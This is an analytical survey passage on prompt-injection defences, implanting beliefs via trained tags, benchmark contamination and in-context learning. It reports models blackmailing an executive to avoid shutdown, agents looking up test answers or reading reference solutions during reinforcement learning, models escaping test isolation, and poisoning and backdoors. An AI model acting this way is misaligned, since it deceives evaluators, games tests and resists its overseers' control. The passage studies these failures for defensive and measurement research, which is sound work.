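Three sets of injections unlike those in training succeeded at most 0.05 per cent of the time against four models. With the same fine-tuning but without the new parts, they succeeded up to 17.8 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues also ran two optimised attacks with full access to their version of Llama 3. These succeeded 1.4 and 1.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50.7 and 48.4 per cent against the undefended model. Setting b to zero in the finished models brought attack success rates on the ordinary tests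 back up to between 8 and 98 per cent, so the protection came mainly from b.

These are the best results of any design described here, but the set-up made the task easier than in practice. In the training examples and the matching test, only the injected sentence was labelled untrusted. The text around it, which the model needed for its task, counted as trusted. In real use, the hostile sentence on a page isn't identified in advance, so software would have to label the whole page untrusted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate text with that label just as strongly as an injection.

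They suggest separating trusted retrieved documents from untrusted ones. That would help a company whose assistant reads both its own manuals and strangers' emails, but it wouldn't help with the kettle page, where the wattage and the small type come from the same shop. Their test of answer quality used general requests from users, so it didn't measure how much answer quality drops when a model can hardly attend to a page it needs.

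### A tag that makes a model believe

Recent evidence that training can make a tag change how a model treats text comes from an experiment with the opposite aim. Synthetic document fine-tuning, the method Slocum and colleagues used to implant false beliefs, requires new training for each set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any claim in a "facts" tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on generated documents, each preceded by a tag containing the claim the document assumed, and masked the tag out of the loss.

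They then put claims the model had never seen in the tag. They counted a response as showing belief if it acted on the claim without citing the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. The trained model also showed little internal sign of treating the claims as false. When the researchers translated its internal activity into words, terms such as "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared far less often than in the original model.

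The 0.86 rate is for claims from the same generator as the training claims. For claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.6 after training on 4,000 claims. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, acted on about 90 per cent of claims but usually named the prompt as its source when it did, so it was mostly following the tag. Training on documents alone also made models act on false claims when the tag was absent. To limit this, Sutradhar and Roger added ordinary conversations with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant claim.

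The tag was less effective at giving the model goals than at making it believe claims. Sutradhar and Roger put the 27-billion-parameter model in a fictional office where it learned that an executive was about to shut it down. When the system prompt gave it the goal of putting results above ethics, it blackmailed the executive in 23 of 60 runs. It did so in 14 runs when the same goal was in the tag, and in 11 with no added goal. The samples are small, but they suggest that training a model to believe the text behind a tag doesn't necessarily make it obey that text to the same extent.

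Training might also produce the reverse, a tag that stops text from influencing the model. The experiment gives some reason for hope, because the tag affected even claims the model had never encountered. The model had therefore learned something general about the tag. Hierarchy training already applies the same principle to commands.

But a protective tag has to meet a much higher standard. An 86 per cent success rate may be enough for a researcher who wants to implant beliefs, and nobody in this experiment was choosing claims to defeat the tag. An attacker would look for text on which an inert tag fails. The tag would also have to work selectively, because the user wants the assistant to use the wattage on the kettle page but distrust the sales pitch.

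The original Qwen3-8B behaved somewhat like this before the extra training. When it went along with a claim in the tag, it almost always said where the claim came from. An assistant handles a shop's page well if it tells its user "according to the shop, the Larkfield is the best kettle". Sutradhar and Roger trained this habit away because they wanted the model to believe the claims. A developer with the opposite aim could reward the habit, although a page written to break it might succeed. The habit would also do little good when an agent acts without reporting to anyone.

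### The argument that no guarantee is possible

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can make an ordinary language model perfectly safe from prompt injection. Some of a model's outputs are control decisions, such as refusing a request, calling a tool or saving something to memory. Perfect safety, as they define it, would require the model to give every control decision the same probability for any two untrusted texts that mean the same thing. They call this property Semantic-Faithful Control.

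An ordinary model converts the word "send" into the same vector, called an embedding, whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Pant and colleagues compared leaked or published system prompts with users' messages and found that 62 to 82 per cent of the distinct tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages.

They then ask how well anyone could recover a text's source from the model's vectors alone. The answer depends on the total variation distance, TV, between the vectors that trusted text produces and those that untrusted text produces. To calculate it, take the difference between the two probabilities of each possible vector, ignore the signs, add up the differences and halve the total. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If half the vectors come from each source, the best possible classifier always picks the source more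 likely to have produced the vector, and its error rate is

error = ½ (1 − TV)

With a distance of 0.98, the error is ½ × 0.02, or 1 per cent. It is zero only if the distance is exactly 1. For a single token without its context, Pant and colleagues' token counts imply a distance of about 0.45 to 0.48, so a classifier given one raw embedding would be wrong 26 to 27 per cent of the time.

The next step in the argument is that the attention formula never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so untrusted text always enters the computation that leads to control decisions.

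Finally, there are endless ways to write the same message. An attacker can paraphrase it, translate it, change the spelling or add meaningless characters. Developers can train the model on only a finite number of these versions, and nothing in its design forces it to treat the rest the same way. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared computation can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control.

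### Where the argument falls short

The claim about shared embeddings is true of raw tokens, but a model computes its actions from the vectors in its later layers. By then, attention has mixed in information from the role tags, so the same word can have different vectors in a system message and on a web page. The error formula gives a positive error at that stage only if the two sets of vectors still overlap, which Pant and colleagues assume but do not derive.

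They offer measurements from Llama 3.1 8B in support. The difference between vectors for system prompts and for users' messages peaked at 0.91 in layer 8 and fell to 0.76 by layer 31. But they measured the maximum mean discrepancy, which, unlike the total variation distance, can be low even when two distributions don't overlap. The classifiers in *ASIDE* made no errors on rotated models, which suggests that the overlap can become very small. This doesn't show that the overlap is zero either, because a finite test could miss a rare collision.

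A larger difficulty is that Semantic-Faithful Control requires a model to react in the same way to every version of a message, but does not require it to refuse unauthorised commands. An assistant that sent the user's files to any website that asked, in whatever language or spelling, would satisfy the definition. An assistant that never obeyed a web page would still violate it if it were slightly more likely to save a note about a page in English than about the same page in French, even though no attacker had gained anything.

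The final step of the proof also claims too much. Training on some versions of a message doesn't guarantee the right behaviour on the others, but the model may still get them all right. In Pant and colleagues' own experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both refused all five injections. The injections did change the length and tone of the answers, which Pant and colleagues take as a sign that untrusted text reaches the relevant computation. They acknowledge that this doesn't violate their definition, because the decision to refuse stayed the same.

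The argument does show, more narrowly, that if nothing in a model's design rules out a failure, good behaviour on the examples a developer has tried cannot prove good behaviour on the rest. This applies both to Guo and colleagues' training and to Opus 5's clean record as a browser agent. But the argument doesn't estimate how often attacks will succeed. If a model misidentifies 1 per cent of sources, the attack success rate could be higher or lower than 1 per cent, because an attacker may be able to find texts in the overlap and use them every time, while a model may refuse a command even when it has misjudged the source.

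### Designs that the argument does not cover

Pant and colleagues exclude designs that separate trusted from untrusted text by construction. One such design uses separate encoders connected only by a narrow interface. Another uses a hard mask to stop attention from carrying untrusted text into the computation of control decisions. They also exclude systems in which a program outside the model decides which tool calls to allow.

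They describe *ASIDE* as an early example of the separation they call for, but it only partly fits. Although an attacker can't forge its label, the rotated vectors pass through the same attention as everything else, and nothing forces the model to ignore commands in them. Zhang and colleagues' design comes closer because it gives untrusted text very little weight. That weight still isn't zero, and the optimised attacks that worked show that a little influence can be enough.

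A hard mask would remove the influence entirely, but the assistant could then learn nothing from the page. Separate encoders let it still use the page, while limiting the influence, if the interface passes on only what the task needs. For the kettle comparison, one model could read the page and pass on only two numbers, the price and the wattage. The instruction in the small type could not then reach the model that writes the recommendation, though a false wattage still could.

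## How test answers reach a model

A design that blocked every command on a web page from reaching the model would still let test answers through, because an answer such as "about 70 °C" is not a command. How much leaked answers distort a score depends on how many leaked and how capable the model already is.

### What leakage does to a score

An examiner can't ask a model every possible question, so they ask a few hundred or a few thousand and use the share it gets right to estimate how it would do on the rest. The estimate is sound only if the test questions are no easier for the model than similar questions it has never seen. A leaked answer makes its own question easier but may not help the model with others.

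Suppose a model can really answer 60 per cent of questions of some kind, a fifth of the test questions have leaked, and the model gets 95 per cent of those right. With p for its true accuracy, f for the leaked share and q for its accuracy on leaked questions, the observed score is

(1 − f) × p + f × q = 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.48 + 0.19 = 0.67

Leakage has added seven points, which is f × (q − p). A rival that scored 65 per cent without leakage would rank below this model despite being better. The same leak would add only one point for a model with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, so weak models gain most. Nobody can work out the true accuracy from the score alone, because 67 per cent could also come from a true accuracy of 67 per cent with no leakage, or of 53 per cent with a third of the questions leaked.

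These numbers are plausible for an old public test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a web search for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The top results contained the answer for 25.3 per cent of the questions, and both the answer and much of the question's wording for 13.8 per cent. The search measures what is on the web, which may differ from what is in a training set.

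As for q, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search the web on six medical benchmarks. It reports that once agents had retrieved the answer, they answered correctly more than 95 per cent of the time, however hard the test. That roughly holds for most of the six benchmarks, but on MedXpertQA, one of the hardest, the agent got only 17 of 23 such questions right (74 per cent).

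### Five routes

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort leaks by the remedies that fail to stop them.

| What reaches the model | Example | Remedy that fails | Remedy that can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item itself | A crawler collects a public test with its answers | Searching for exact copies, if someone has reworded the item | Keeping the test private |
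| Its source document | A private genetics test draws on published case reports | Keeping the test private | Tracking the sources, or writing questions that combine several |
| A later-known outcome | A test asks the model to predict which gene causes a disease, but its training text reports the discovery | Tracking the sources, which are older than the discovery | Asking about matters still unresolved when the training text ends |
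| A familiar pattern | A new word problem follows a common template | Writing new questions | Altering the questions and comparing scores |
| An answer acquired during the test | An agent finds the answer online | Anything done to the training data | Isolating the agent and reading the record of what it did |

Whether something counts as a leak depends on what the examiner wants to measure. If a model learned the boiling point of water on Everest from a physics textbook, its correct answer is a fair result on a question that tests knowledge of physics. But if the question tests reasoning about air pressure, the textbook is a source document that lets the model skip the reasoning. Angulo and colleagues accept this, and treat earlier access as contamination only when it lets a model reach the score without having the claimed ability.

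They also say that a private test closes only the route through the item itself. This is slightly too strong, since an agent can't look up a question and answer that nobody has posted. But the agent may still find the document the examiner used to write the question.

### Memorising the item

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how many copies of a test a model has to train on before it can write out the answers. Most earlier experiments used multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to rate the right option above a few others. Schaeffer and colleagues used MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that require a written solution. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the problems and solutions. They trained one model for each combination they tried.

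Models trained on 10 or fewer copies of MATH scored about as badly as those trained on none. With around 100 copies, scores rose close to the maximum. MATH contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies would be 2 per cent of the largest model's training text, much more than a crawler is likely to collect by accident.

The models had memorised the solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, no model got more than 0.04 per cent right. But models this small also got almost nothing right without leaked copies, so the experiment can't show whether a more capable model would learn some mathematics from the solutions.

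Even one copy lowered the loss. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the clean models' loss on the MATH solutions and estimated the level it would approach with unlimited computing power. Almost every model trained on one or more copies had a loss below that level. The estimate is a long extrapolation from small models. Still, training on the copies evidently made the right tokens more probable well before the models could produce whole solutions.

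A model reciting a memorised solution can make a mistake at any token. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 and the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the model reproduces a 100-token solution 37 per cent of the time and a 400-token solution 2 per cent of the time. Developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but only halved the scores of models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test.

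Fresh training text also weakened the leak's effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained on up to 16 times as much text, the heavily contaminated models got worse at predicting the MATH solutions. Extra clean text did not weaken Souly and colleagues' backdoors, probably because mathematical language is much more common in ordinary text than a rare trigger. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate practice problems helped models that had seen few copies of the test, but it raised the loss of models that had seen more than 10, which partly forgot what they had memorised. Limiting the influence of any one record would give little protection against a hundred copies of it.

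### Learning the pattern

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for duplicates of test questions. They counted a training example as a duplicate if it set the same task in different words, or a broader task that includes it. A program compared each question with a 1 per cent sample of the pre-training data and all the data from later stages, and a language model judged the closest matches. Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76 per cent of those from CodeForces, a programming contest. The best of the standard filters for removing test questions caught only 6.5 per cent of the duplicates.

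The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores. The team has since fixed the error.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of reworded questions by replacing 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples with four variants each of 125 questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Three models fine-tuned on the altered set scored 10 to 11 points higher on 125 other MuSR questions than versions fine-tuned on the unchanged examples. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the comparison model got worse. The number of variants per question matched the rate found for MBPP, but 5 per cent of the examples resembled questions from a single test, which may be more than usual.

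Unlike Schaeffer and colleagues' models, these models improved on questions they had not been trained on. They were far larger, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and already had some ability that training could build on.

This makes it harder to say whether the gain is leakage or learning. Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalisation, because scores on a related test of detective stories mostly stayed flat. But Olmo 3 already did little better than chance on that test, so the flat scores are weak evidence of that. In another experiment, training on duplicates of MBPP questions raised Olmo 3's score on a related programming test, HumanEval, from 55 to 67 per cent. Such training is not a problem for a buyer who wants a model for short Python exercises, but anyone who takes a higher MuSR score as a sign of better general reasoning could be badly misled.

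### Finding answers during the test

An agent with a search tool may find test answers even if it was not trained on them. Wang and colleagues ran the open agent Tongyi Deep Research on about 2,100 questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions. For nearly a quarter of them, it retrieved a page containing both the question and the answer. When it found such a page, its current answer was right in 19 per cent of cases, and one step later it was right in 79 per cent. Having no answer counted as wrong.

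The effect on the overall score was much smaller. Leaving out the questions with leaked answers lowered the agent's accuracy from about 87 to about 85 per cent. With search disabled, it scored 72 per cent, so most of the benefit of searching probably came from pages that didn't give away the answer.

Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams. But it scored 97 per cent without search and 99 per cent with it. By the formula above, leaking 60 per cent of the answers to a model that already gets 97 per cent right can add at most 0.6 × 0.03, or about two points.

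Wang and colleagues' largest estimate of score inflation, 4 per cent, is for 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. Their agent retrieved the answers to only three of these questions, which could have added at most two percentage points to its score. The estimate seems to come from comparing the overall score with the score on questions for which the search returned no suspicious web address. Those questions may have been harder, which would also explain a lower score.

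Rates are lower in tests where agents have internet access for other purposes. Hamin and Edelman (2025), of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the records of CAISI's earlier tests. Agents had succeeded by finding a solution online in at least 0.3 per cent of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.1 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix real bugs in open-source software. The SWE-bench agents had internet access so that they could install the software they needed.

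Agents can also find answers without the internet. CAISI discovered that some agents had found a Cybench solution accidentally included in a configuration file. CAISI distinguishes such cases from grader gaming, in which an agent exploits the scoring program. An agent that crashes a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness has cheated, but this isn't leakage because the agent hasn't learned an answer.

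Reinforcement learning could make agents look for answers more often, since rewarding an agent for passing a test also rewards it for looking up the solution. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) describe a training run at the AI company Poolside whose score on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20 per cent over a weekend, to about 64 per cent, which would have topped the leaderboard. The tricks they list are reading the project's local version history, finding the reference solution on GitHub, and searching the wider web for it.

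### The case of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of progress in coding. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. The benchmark's 500 tasks come from 12 public Python projects, so the original fixes, release notes and discussions are all online.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task in at least some cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number.

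In another case, the hidden tests required a setting that wasn't in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting, which was in the project's release notes. Those notes were not part of the benchmark, so keeping the benchmark private wouldn't have kept this information from the model.

Many of the tasks were also faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious problems in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Most of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. If a model could pass those 82 only with inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84 per cent. In that case, since the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent, further gains could easily come from leakage.

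OpenAI found evidence that models do better on tasks they saw in training, but did not estimate how many points this added to their scores. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the same probing found fewer and milder cases of leakage. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks are broken.

### Keeping the answers out of training

Benchmark authors can put a canary string, a long string found nowhere else, in every file of the benchmark. Developers can then search their training data for the string and drop any document that contains it. Neither a canary nor the line "Do not train on this content" affects the training step itself, but a canary gives the developer's filter an exact string to match. This fails if the developer doesn't filter for the canary or if someone copies the questions without it. Several leading models have been able to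 recite the canary from BIG-bench, an early benchmark that used one. This shows that they trained on a document containing the string, though that document could have been an article about the benchmark.

Authors can also make the files harder to collect. OpenAI recommends passwords, and NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, suggests sharing solutions only on request.

A fully private test offers more protection, but running it can expose the questions to the model's developer. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that developers are often unwilling to hand over a model's parameters, so an examiner may have to send the questions to the developer's servers. Outsiders also can't check private questions for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified.

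Questions written after a model's training data was collected avoid the problem for a while. Once published, they soon enter new training sets, and replacing them makes it hard to compare this year's models with last year's. New questions can also follow the same pattern as older ones the model may have seen in training.

Altering the questions can reveal a model's reliance on both memorised answers and familiar patterns. An examiner changes names, numbers or irrelevant details and compares the new score with the original. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models' accuracy was up to 13 per cent lower on a newly written equivalent of GSM8K, a school mathematics test. A small drop is less conclusive, because the alterations may have made the questions harder. With 500 questions in each version and scores around 67 per cent, two independent samples can easily differ by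 six points by chance, so the seven-point inflation in the earlier example would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

### Isolation and outside audits

Cutting off an agent's network access stops it from looking up answers online, but it may still find solutions in the test environment. Isolation also prevents examiners from testing how well an agent researches the live web. Wang and colleagues suggest giving all agents the same closed collection of sources, which helps only if the test doesn't come from those sources. Valyu, a commercial agent that appears to search mainly scholarly material, found none of the answers to 100 MedQA questions, but had a leakage rate of 78 per cent on a test written from articles in PubMed, a medical database.

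Isolation can also fail. Angulo and colleagues describe how models under test got past it in July 2026. Examiners therefore also need to monitor the boundary and read the record of each run.

Leakage through training is harder for outsiders to check, because they can't see most commercial training sets. A black-box audit tries to detect it from the model's output alone. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) have a model predict selected tokens of a document, first from the preceding text alone and then with extracts from three similar documents added before that text. The extracts tend to help the model's predictions if the document is new to it, but tend to interfere with them if it has memorised the document.

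The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that went from right to wrong. In one patent from a small model's training data, the extracts made 11 predictions wrong and corrected 2, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a newer patent, they made 1 wrong and corrected 10, for a score of 1/11, or 0.09. Across 11 open models, a dataset from the training data scored higher than an unseen one about 95 per cent of the time.

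The method did not work on leading commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the document. With Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the scores didn't clearly separate datasets the models had probably seen from new ones. Lau and colleagues suggest that a strong model predicts common text so well that the extracts change very little. They also concede that such evidence can't prove that a developer used particular data. Benchmark creators might get clearer evidence by planting a harmless backdoor in their benchmark.

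### What published scores disclose

Readers of a score therefore depend heavily on what its publisher discloses. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check 41 documents: 12 reports by developers on their own models, 20 papers presenting benchmarks and 9 third-party reports. They excluded three as unsuitable, and none of the remaining 38 addressed all five routes. Only 5 per cent fully described a precaution against leakage of the test items themselves. 8 per cent did so for outcomes that became known later, 8 per cent for familiar patterns, and none for source documents. Among the 21 documents whose models could reach outside information during the test, one described a control on answers acquired that way.

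The coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted form of kappa, whose basic formula is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across the eight things the coders judged, including the five routes, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. When one coder repeated part of the work, kappa between the two sets of judgments was 0.84.

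Some of the low values reflect how little the documents disclosed. For source documents, the coders gave the same rating 79 per cent of the time, but kappa was 0.00 because two people who nearly always write "absent" will often agree by chance. For acquired answers, agreement was poor even by a measure designed for such lopsided ratings, and many disagreements were about whether the route applied.

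The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. They also cover only the first capability score in each document, and a developer may have documented another score better. But ratings of "absent" were so common that publishers probably do disclose little about leakage.

### Questions a model can answer but not learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing benchmarks in a form that a model can answer but not learn from. When a model reads a question, each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which the model uses in attention when it processes later tokens. Software caches them so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the question for each new token. Al-Lawati and colleagues would publish this cache instead of the question, along with one more vector that the model needs to begin its answer. The correct answers would stay in plain text for marking.

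An ordinary training program couldn't use the cached question, because it needs the token at each position to compute the loss, and the cache contains only vectors. If a crawler collected the file, the model might learn the list of answers, but not which questions they belonged to.

This would protect well against accidents but, like loss masking, not against a developer who wanted to cheat. They could load the cache, have the model predict the published answer, and update the parameters using the loss on the answer's tokens.

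Someone might also recover the question from the cache. Al-Lawati and colleagues discuss mathematical attacks that do this, which work on an older form of attention but much less well on newer ones. Asking the model to repeat the question might be enough, because the proposal requires a model to respond to the cache much as it would to the original question, and a model can usually repeat a question in its context. The wording is therefore harder to keep secret when the cache is a more faithful substitute for the question.

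The method would also be hard to use in practice, because each model computes different vectors. Examiners would have to translate the cache for every model they test, and translation errors could change the score. The method works only for models with the Transformer design, which most language models use, and it suits single questions much better than tasks in which an agent's actions change what it sees next.

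Even if all these measures worked, they would only stop answers from reaching the model through the test item itself. Source documents, later outcomes and familiar patterns would still enter training as ordinary text. An agent that can repeat the question can also search the web for the answer.

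## Do the three failures have one cause?

A test score can rise because an agent looked up the answers or because a model memorised them in training, and no one can tell which happened from the score alone. Similarities like this support the best argument for a single cause, which is that training on a text and reading it are the same sort of event and differ mainly in how long the effect lasts.

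The three failures share much of their mechanism, since neither the attention score nor the training update has a term for a text's source. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) attributes prompt injection to this design, because attention does not distinguish instructions from untrusted data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang accept that delimiters and system prompts help, but point out that these don't separate instructions from data cryptographically, so an attacker can get past them without breaking a cipher.

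A model can also pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt (in-context learning). Its parameters don't change, but it behaves much as if it had trained on the examples. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), this "blurs the traditional boundary between training and inference" (running the finished model). On this view, a hostile page in the context temporarily poisons the model, and looking up a test answer temporarily contaminates it.

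### Context as a temporary change of parameters

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) gave this idea a mathematical form. Suppose a prompt gives two examples of an unknown rule, that 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 4, and asks what 3 becomes. One way to find out is to train a tiny model, y = wx, on the examples. If w starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives

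w = (η/N) × (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_N y_N)

With two examples and a learning rate η of 0.4, w is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6.

Attention can produce the same number without training anything. If each example's score is its input times the new input, the scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. Adding up the examples' outputs, weighted by these scores and the same factor of 0.2, gives 0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 6. Von Oswald and colleagues proved more generally that a single attention layer with suitable parameters can perform exactly one step of gradient descent. When they trained such layers on problems of this kind, the layers learned to do the same.

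The result holds for a much simplified model. Its attention has no exponentials, the attention weights need not add up to one, each token holds both an input and its output, and the task is to fit a linear formula to numbers. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) criticises the theory for these restrictions and for requiring parameters of a particular form. The original team expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

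A later result drops most of the restrictions. After attention, each layer of a language model passes each token's vector through a small network, which begins by multiplying the vector by a matrix of parameters, W. Let a be the vector that attention produces for a token without the context, and a_C the vector it produces with the context. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that adding the context has the same effect on the output as leaving it out and changing W by

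ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a_C − a), because aᵀa equals ‖a‖². Therefore (W + ΔW)a = Wa_C, and the rest of the network receives the same numbers whether the weights change from W to W + ΔW or the activation changes from a to a_C.

The simplest case uses single numbers instead of vectors. Suppose W is 3, and attention produces 2 without the kettle page and 4 with it. With the page, the network computes 3 × 4 = 12. Without the page, it would get the same result if W were 6, because 6 × 2 = 12.

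Real models have further parts that need their own corrections. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) works these out for every token position and for layers beyond the first, but tests them only on number-fitting tasks. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covers the designs behind Gemma, Llama and most other current open models. In one test, Goldwaser and colleagues asked the small model Gemma 3 1B to give a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the request and changed the model's parameters instead, recalculating the change for each new token. At high numerical precision, the altered model chose the same token as the original at every step. In this limited sense, the claim on Schneier on Security that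 language models modify themselves in response to their input has been proved mathematically.

### What the equivalence leaves out

The theorem is too general to explain why any of the three failures happens. It holds for the user's own question as well as for a hostile page, and even for an untrained model with random parameters. An explanation of prompt injection has to distinguish a page that hijacks an assistant from one that only informs it, but both change W in the theorem's sense.

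The change also varies from token to token. In the example, W had to rise from 3 to 6. For another token, attention might produce 2 without the page and 3 with it, and W would then have to be 4.5. Dherin and colleagues therefore doubt that a single fixed change can reproduce a context exactly, although they could approximate one in a small model. Training, by contrast, makes a single change that applies to every token the model reads afterwards.

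Equal outputs don't show that a model gets them by the same process, either. No computer calculates ΔW when a model reads a page, and Goldwaser and colleagues warn that their result does not imply that the model carries out this learning algorithm. Dherin and colleagues can write the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, but concede that any series of added changes can be written that way. Their number-fitting experiment is better evidence of a real likeness. They trained a small model on the same examples it had read in context, and the changes from training and from reading reduced its errors similarly and pointed in much the same direction.

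Training a language model on a text can have a very different effect from letting it read the text in its context. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using the same facts. One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some of them, the name always came before the description. The researchers tested the reverse by giving the model one of these descriptions and measuring whether it rated the right name above three wrong ones. With the whole dataset in its context, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, though chance was 25 per cent. Fine-tuning had taught it to expect other celebrities' names after a description, so it chose those.

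The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger, connected body of knowledge. It also closed when the researchers had a model draw inferences from the facts in context and added those inferences to the training data. This may explain why the false claims Slocum and colleagues trained into their models affected so many answers, since the many varied documents for each claim spelled out its consequences. A single false page can mislead a model when it appears in the context but have very little effect when it is only in the training data.

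Backdoors taught by examples show how prompt injection and training poisoning are alike and how they differ. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an earlier attack, BadChain, that changes how a model reasons by putting a trigger into worked examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. But the attacker has to get those examples into the prompt every time, whereas a backdoor planted in training stays in the model after the poisoned documents are gone.

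### Removing one weakness at a time

If the failures had a single cause, removing it should end all of them. The missing ability to treat text as inert has three parts, so one test is to ask which failures would remain if developers had supplied each part perfectly.

Suppose first that a model never obeys text that has no authority to instruct it. A command on a retrieved page could then no longer make it forward the user's mail, and prompt injection in the strict sense would disappear. False statements on the page could still mislead it. *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses false statements that contain no instructions and calls its goal "related to, but distinct from, prompt injection". In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a few false passages to the collections that automated fact-checkers search. The fact-checkers reached wrong verdicts even when they had also retrieved credible evidence,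 and they repeated the errors in their justifications.

The backdoors planted by example would also survive, because the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' documents contains no instructions. Test-set leakage would survive too, because a model that gives a memorised answer, such as the boiling point of water on Everest, is following only the examiner's instructions.

Suppose instead that a model never believes text that someone has flagged. A flagged false passage would lose its effect, and so would a flagged page from which an agent might copy a test answer. A backdoor that depends on a stated fact, like Hu and colleagues', would presumably fail too. A backdoor that depends on imitation would still work, because a model can produce gibberish after an odd word without believing anything. The model could also still recite memorised solutions to mathematics problems, since it can do that without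 treating them as true.

Most injected commands would still work on an assistant that disbelieved everything it read, because a command such as "forward this email" is neither true nor false. The exceptions are commands that rely on a false claim, such as the kettle shop's claim that it gives prices only to visitors who leave a phone number. An assistant that disbelieved everything on the shop's page would also be unable to compare the kettles.

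Finally, suppose the model never learns from flagged text during training. If the right documents were flagged, this would stop both poisoning and the leakage of test items through training, but it would do nothing about text the model receives after training.

An experiment comes close to testing this last case. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents on potentially dangerous topics in biology. The models knew little about those topics, and they withstood much more fine-tuning on them than models with other safeguards did. But the filtering did not stop them from answering questions on the same topics well when the prompt contained the abstract of a relevant research paper.

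The same experiment suggests that flags have limits even within training. Filtering worked for specialised knowledge, but other researchers who filtered out toxic text did not reliably get safer models. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that models may learn precise facts from a few documents but can develop a general tendency without them. Leaked answers may divide similarly. A model can learn the answer to an obscure question only from a document that contains it, but it can learn a common question pattern from thousands of harmless documents.

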